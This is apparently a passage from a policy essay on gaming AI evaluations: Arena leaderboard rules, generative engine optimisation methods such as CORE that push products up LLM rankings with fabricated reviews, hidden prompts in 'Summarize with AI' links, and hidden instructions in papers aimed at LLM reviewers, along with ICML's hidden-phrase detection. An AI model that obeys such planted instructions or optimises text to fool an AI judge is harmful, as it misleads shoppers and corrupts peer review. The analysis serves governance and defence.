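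The style correction doesn't always carry over to other uses either. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that style had different effects on answers from search systems, so Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula in August 2025. In battles that start in the middle of a conversation, visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers, so Arena added corrections for both biases in May 2026. Since July 2026, Arena has ranked models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by preference, which addresses a weakness that no style correction can fix.

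### Fake votes

Buying or fabricating votes has no legitimate use, so a rule can ban it regardless of purpose. Such votes are hard to recognise, though, and a small number could matter. If a chatbot has won half of its 1,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, about 30 extra wins would raise its score by 10 points. With 5,000 votes, it would take about 150. These figures come from a simple calculation, not a measured attack, and ignore the site's filters and the weights in its regression.

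Arena has strengthened these filters since 2025. It discards votes if the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4% of the total. It also limits how often the same prompt can count, which removes around 10%. In September 2025 it began to exclude users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The changelog gives no figure for the votes this removes, and the filter would probably miss people who vote dishonestly in an ordinary-looking pattern.

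### What the rules now require

The current rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, cover only models that a company developed itself and made available worldwide through open weights, a public API or a public service. A developer can get a score listed before release if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. The April 2026 version included a sentence letting developers choose a system prompt for their model, but the current version does not.

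Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena has followed some of them:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the developer, who may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several variants, subject to capacity |
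| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Arena usually shows all public models equally often, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

LMArena had promised that if a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. The rule it adopted covers any model that went through anonymous testing, but it sets no specific number of votes. The score is "preliminary" until the model has "enough" new ones.

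They also don't specify whether the early votes stay in the final score. Arena can leave votes out. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though the changelog gives no reason.

### Which rules outsiders can check

Anyone can check whether a model is publicly available. Checking whether it is the same model that Arena tested is harder, but doesn't require knowing the developer's purpose. If the weights are open and the battles are published, outsiders can run the released model on the same prompts and compare the answers. Users noticed the difference between the tested and released versions of Maverick.

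Votes alone are a weak test of whether two models differ. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, only a gap of about 28 points is clear evidence of a difference. Developers can also change a model behind an API at any time, so the comparison has to continue after launch. The written confirmation still helps because it makes a mismatch a breach of a specific promise, which prevents the kind of argument over interpretation that followed Maverick. However, it applies only to scores listed before a release, not to every anonymous test.

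Outsiders can't count private variants reliably. Singh and colleagues had to infer the number from a sample of battles and consider their count conservative. Arena gives each anonymous model its own label, so it could publish a count for each developer. Readers could then estimate how much of a score might be luck.

Such a count would miss variants that a developer compares elsewhere, which is becoming easier. Arena suggests using AutoEval, its ranking by a reward model trained on visitors' votes, to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full test with human voters. For models released after April 2026, the rank correlation between AutoEval and human votes was above 0.98. That figure may not hold for variants that developers pick from hundreds for their high AutoEval scores, since picking this way favours variants that the reward model overrates.

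Arena also has a financial interest in how these rules work. It reports annualised revenue of $100 million. Sacra's investor research report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* says that AI laboratories pay Arena for evaluation campaigns, priced by the number of battles, votes and prompts. A limit on private testing could therefore reduce Arena's income. This financial interest is a good reason to prefer rules that outsiders can check, though it doesn't show that Arena enforces its rules unfairly.

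Arena has no rule against tuning a model for the leaderboard, and it shares conversations with developers so that they can improve unreleased models. A ban would be hard to enforce because a developer who trains on visitors' votes to make a chatbot more helpful uses the same data and the same algorithm as one who only wants a higher rank. An investigator would need internal messages or an admission to tell them apart.

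Comparing a model's results with those on other tests, as in Singh and colleagues' training experiment, can show that it improved only on Arena-like prompts. But the developer may simply have wanted a pleasant chatbot. LMArena complained that Meta had not made clear that Maverick was tuned to please voters, and did not object to the tuning itself. The experimental version could apparently have kept second place under the current rules if Meta had released it to the public.

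## Rules for publishers who optimise for AI search and AI reviewers

Publishers can also optimise text for a language model they don't train or run. When a shopper asks an AI search system for the best office chair, the model reads pages from companies that want to sell chairs. Generative engine optimisation means writing or changing web content so that such systems mention or favour it.

AI search usually has two stages. According to its guide for website owners, Google first retrieves relevant pages with its ordinary ranking systems, and a model then writes an answer from them. The model also runs related searches of its own. If a user asks about a lawn full of weeds, it might search for the best herbicides.

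A publisher therefore has two things to optimise. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how to govern the practice, describe them roughly as follows:

retrieval: maximise the average similarity between the page and the queries that users are likely to type

answer: maximise the product's average prominence in the answers, given the k pages that the model reads

Because of the cut-off at k pages, a small change can have a large effect. If the model reads ten pages, a page can start to influence the answer by moving from 11th to 10th place, but not by moving from 40th to 30th. Wen, Zhang and colleagues slightly reworded 30 questions and compared the websites that different models cited. The websites changed for 13% of the questions with GPT-4o, 83% with GPT-5.4 and 100% with three Gemini models. They don't report how much the citations change when a question is repeated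 word for word, so some of this may be randomness.

### What rewriting can achieve

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimisation" in a study first released in 2023. They had a language model rewrite web pages, for example by adding statistics, quotations or technical terms, and measured how visible the pages became in AI answers. Wen, Zhang and colleagues point out that this study and most later academic ones assumed the model would read the altered page. Commercial services can't assume that, so they publish many variants on their clients' sites and on outside platforms such as Reddit, then track which ones AI search systems cite.

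Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*, report much larger effects with a method called CORE. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 lists of ten products from Amazon search results, covering 15 categories. The models largely kept Amazon's order, so the last product almost never rose into the top five.

CORE adds text to that last product's description. One version drafts the text, has the target model rank the list, and revises the draft until the ranking is close to the desired one. Another uses a small open model as a stand-in for the target to calculate which changes would help. With the most effective kind of text, the last product reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%.

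One kind of text CORE adds imitates a customer review and describes a purchase nobody made. CORE's success rates therefore don't show how much an honest rewrite could achieve.

Measured gains in ranking depend on the test conditions. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 methods on 729 products, books, news articles and other items. They shuffled each list into ten orders and used the item's median rank. With a Llama model doing the ranking, the strongest method, which repeatedly tests new text against the ranking model, moved 24% of items into first place. A single rewrite that combined several styles moved 22%. The average gains were about 1.6 and 1.1 places, respectively, on a ten-item list.

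One set of altered texts gained five times as much under its inventors' own evaluation script as under the shared test. The shared test didn't include CORE, so CORE's results might also shrink under it.

These experiments used fixed lists, but people have used similar techniques on live systems. Wen, Zhang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on prompts hidden in "Summarize with AI" links to make assistants recommend particular companies.

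### Google's rule

Google's spam policy has explicitly covered AI answers since 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* quotes the older definition of spam, which mentioned only deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new definition adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls the change a clarification.

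Google's guide also encourages optimisation, recommending first-hand experience, clear headings, good images and pages that search engines can easily read. But a publisher who makes separate pages for every variation of a query breaks the spam policy if the aim is "primarily to manipulate rankings or generative AI responses in Google Search". The same pages could be acceptable if the publisher made them mainly to help readers.

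Many of the practices that Google's spam policy names depend on purpose in this way:

| Practice | What an outsider can observe | Purpose required by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cloaking | Users and search engines see different content | "intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users" |
| Hidden text or links | Visitors can't easily see the content | "solely to manipulate search engines" |
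| Keyword stuffing | Keywords or numbers fill the page | "in an attempt to manipulate rankings" |
| Link spam | Someone creates links to or from a site | "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings" |
| Scaled content abuse | A publisher generates many pages | "primary purpose of manipulating search rankings" |
| Expired domain abuse | A new owner reuses an old domain for content of little value | "primarily to manipulate search rankings" |
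| Scraping | A site copies content from other sites | "with the purpose of manipulating search rankings" |
| Site reputation abuse | An established site hosts third-party content | "mainly because of that host's already-established ranking signals" |
| Hacked content | Someone adds content to a site without permission | None |
| Machine-generated traffic | Someone sends Google automated queries without permission | None |
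| Thin affiliation | A site copies a merchant's product text and adds nothing | None |

The definitions of doorway pages, misleading functionality and sneaky redirects also depend on purpose, while those of malicious practices (such as malware) and of spam that users post on other people's sites mostly don't. In total, 11 of the 16 main practices are defined at least partly by purpose.

In clear cases, Google can apply these tests without knowing what a publisher was thinking. Suppose a plumber publishes 40 pages, one for each town, with local prices and call-out times, and a competitor publishes 40 pages that differ only in the town's name. The competitor's pages add almost nothing for readers, so the only plausible reason for them is to attract searches. The plumber's pages are harder to judge, because the plumber may have wanted both to inform customers and to appear in more searches.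 Someone then has to weigh the two motives to decide whether the pages were made "primarily" to attract searches.

The policy doesn't name some techniques sold as AI search optimisation, such as "inauthentic mentions", which include planted recommendations on other sites. PPC Land lists these mentions among the practices that the policy covers, but the guide says only that seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Google could still act, because it reserves the right to penalise any type of spam.

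Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. The site may then rank lower or disappear from the results. When reviewers judge third-party content on an established site, they consider whether its design and quality match the rest of the site, who it names as its author, and whether the same text appears elsewhere, but no single factor is decisive.

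In one of Google's examples, a business publication hosts an unsigned article with links to a marketplace for CBD oils. The text is copied from that marketplace, and nothing else on the site links to the article. Google would probably act against it, but not against a clearly labelled coupon section that a publisher edits together with a commercial partner. Details like these make a page's purpose easier to judge, but publishers can also learn from them what to imitate, and adding a byline or matching the site's design takes little effort.

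Google doesn't apply manual actions for this practice in results shown to users in the European Economic Area. It may instead treat the third-party pages as separate from the main site and rank them on their own merits. This removes the advantage of the host's reputation and does less harm than a manual action would if Google has misjudged the publisher's purpose.

### When the appearance of purpose becomes a target

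Nimase and colleagues tested how well an AI judge can recognise purpose. They asked a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. The threshold was set so that the judge wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. These are some of the results:

| Edit | Moved to first place | Flagged by the judge |
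|---|---|---|
| Quotations added | 15% | 76% |
| Statistics added | 10% | 74% |
| Text tested repeatedly against the ranking model, written by Llama | 24% | 60% |
| Several styles combined | 22% | 31% |
| Text tested repeatedly against the ranking model, written by Qwen | 22% | 22% |
| More authoritative tone | 9% | 10% |

The judge flagged added statistics and quotations most often, although true statistics are a normal way to inform a buyer. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the additions were true. The judge missed 78% of the texts that Qwen had written and tested against the ranking model, a practice much closer to what people mean by manipulation. If 100 of 1,000 descriptions were of this kind, the judge would flag 22 of them and wrongly flag 54 others.

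The false-alarm rate also varied between catalogues. A threshold set to flag 5% of original descriptions in four of the datasets flagged 43% of those in the fifth. A keyword filter caught different edits, so combining the two helped, but texts from the Qwen search still kept almost half of their average gain.

A publisher could also try to fool the judge, which none of these methods did, by optimising a text to look honest in purpose. Huang, Cheng and Zeng (2026), in *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization*, propose a method that improves a text's ranking while making its intent seem less manipulative to readers. It uses Langevin dynamics, a procedure that combines many small guided changes with random ones, and is also meant to preserve quality and factual consistency. They present it as a way to gain visibility without weakening users' trust. The abstract gives no results.

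Accurate text that sounds less pushy may well be better for readers. But the publisher still wants a higher rank, and the text now gives less evidence of that aim. Beigi and colleagues gave their hacker model a similar objective by rewarding it for a high score and for appearing genuine to the auditor.

### Declaring payment and declaring technique

Wen, Zhang and colleagues argue that honest and malicious publishers pursue the same objective under different constraints. Honest publishers make true facts clearer and easier to retrieve, while malicious ones invent statistics and endorsements or insert instructions for the model to recommend a product. An enforcer can check whether a statistic is true without knowing why the publisher added it.

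Wen, Zhang and colleagues want AI search companies to label answers that rely on sources with a commercial connection, because a source can hide a commercial interest even when its claims are true. The label would appear only when there was a clear sign of a connection, such as an affiliate link, a sponsorship tag or machine-readable funding information. They suggest testing the wording and placement of labels first, because too many labels could make readers distrust accurate content.

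Rules that require disclosure of payment have precedents. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to label paid advertisements clearly. Google allows paid links if the publisher tags them as sponsored or as links that should bring no ranking credit. The tag removes most of the reason to buy links for ranking, so Google doesn't need to ask why someone bought a tagged link. Payments also leave contracts and bank records, which an investigator can compare with what the publisher declared.

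The proposed labels would still miss many paid sources, because publishers add most of these signs themselves. Suppose AI answers use 100 paid sources and 30 are tagged. A system that responds only to tags would never label an independent source by mistake, but it would miss the other 70 paid sources, and readers might assume those were independent. Wen, Zhang and colleagues accept some missed cases in order to avoid false labels. But they also warn that companies that hide their commercial motives can outperform those that advertise openly, and a label that depends on voluntary tags could strengthen the incentive to hide them.

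Wen, Zhang and colleagues go further and call for "explicit attribution when optimization is present", which would be much harder to apply. A publisher who follows Google's advice on headings and images is optimising, so nearly every professional website would need a notice, and the notice would tell readers very little. A narrower rule could cover only text tuned against an AI search system's answers. But the finished page may look like any other, and if a company did the work itself, there would be no contract or invoice as evidence. Wen, Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to spam enforcement, but spam rules mostly forbid techniques instead of requiring publishers to declare them.

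The closest precedent comes from academic publishing. The machine learning conference ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models, and rejects papers if extensive use was not disclosed. ICLR says extensive or careless use often leads to false claims and invented references, which people can check. Careful use would leave no such evidence, so a rule like this mainly catches careless authors.

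Wen, Zhang and colleagues also propose measuring effects directly. Auditors would send AI search systems a fixed set of queries every day for two weeks, then once a week, and record which sites appear. They estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 searches would cost $50 to $300, or up to $975 if GPT-5.4 also writes the answers. Such an audit could show that a product had suddenly become more visible, but someone would still have to compare the product with its description to find out whether the product had improved or only the description had changed.

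### Hidden text in research papers

Researchers have also tried to influence AI reviewers. In 2025, the organisers of ICML, another machine learning conference, learnt that some submissions might contain hidden instructions for a language model to write a favourable review. Authors can hide such text from human readers by changing its font or colour.

A July 2025 statement in ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls submitting a paper with a hidden prompt scientific misconduct if the prompt is "intended to obtain a favorable review from an LLM". Reviewers weren't allowed to use language models to write their reviews, but ICML didn't accept this as an excuse. It compared the authors to people who offer a bribe to someone who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's board but didn't reject the papers,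 because the conference was about a week away.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* for 2026 forbids text inserted "with the intention to manipulate LLMs". The conference can reject all of an author's submissions for this, even if some co-authors didn't know about it.

ICML then put its own hidden text into the submissions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, who helped to organise the conference, explain how in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). Reviewers worked under either Policy A, which banned all use of language models, or Policy B, which allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews.

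For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction, invisible to human readers, for a language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review.

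ICML found 795 violations of Policy A, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. It rejected 497 papers submitted by the 398 of those reviewers who were reviewing in connection with their own submissions. The true number of violations was probably higher, because models did not always follow the hidden instruction (most did so more than 80% of the time in earlier tests) and reviewers could remove the instruction or rewrite the text.

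Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the reviewers' intentions. They didn't need to, because Policy A banned any use of a language model. Policy B is harder to enforce because it lets reviewers give a model the paper to understand it, but not to ask for its weaknesses, and the hidden text alone doesn't show which they did. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* acknowledges that allowing models to polish reviews rules out some detection tools. The organisers acted only on violations of Policy A.

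### What separates the two kinds of hidden text

Both authors and organisers hid instructions from human readers to change what a language model wrote. The organisers, unlike the authors, had authority over the conference, but ICML's rules don't use that difference to decide which hidden instructions are acceptable. In February 2026, ICML said it wouldn't penalise papers whose authors had added prompts only to detect reviewers' use of language models.

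Prior notice makes ICML's penalties fairer. Reviewers under Policy A had explicitly agreed to the ban, and the detection method was public for almost the whole review period. But a request for praise in a paper would be unacceptable even if authors announced it, because it could still bias a review written by a model.

Announcing a detection method can also make it less effective. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, hid similar prompts in its 2026 submissions. Its organisers told The Transmitter that they couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for the conference, first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added the hidden text. He withdrew the objection after finding prompts in a second paper and reading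 about them online. He also objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage trust.

Whether hidden text changes a review's verdict is a better test than authority or notice. A request for praise can raise a paper's score, while an instruction to include two odd phrases should leave it unchanged. Organisers could check this by having a model review the paper several times with and without the hidden text and comparing the scores. They wouldn't need to know the intent behind the text.

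The same test applies to one defence of hidden requests for praise. *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process*, by radiologyai, reports that some researchers described these requests as both a trap for reviewers who used AI and a protest against them. But a neutral hidden phrase would have caught the same reviewers without improving the paper's chances.

Even a neutral phrase can affect the outcome if an author plants it, because the author could report unfavourable AI-written reviews and say nothing about favourable ones. ICML's organisers, by contrast, added phrases to every submission and removed all the Policy A reviews they caught, whatever the verdict.
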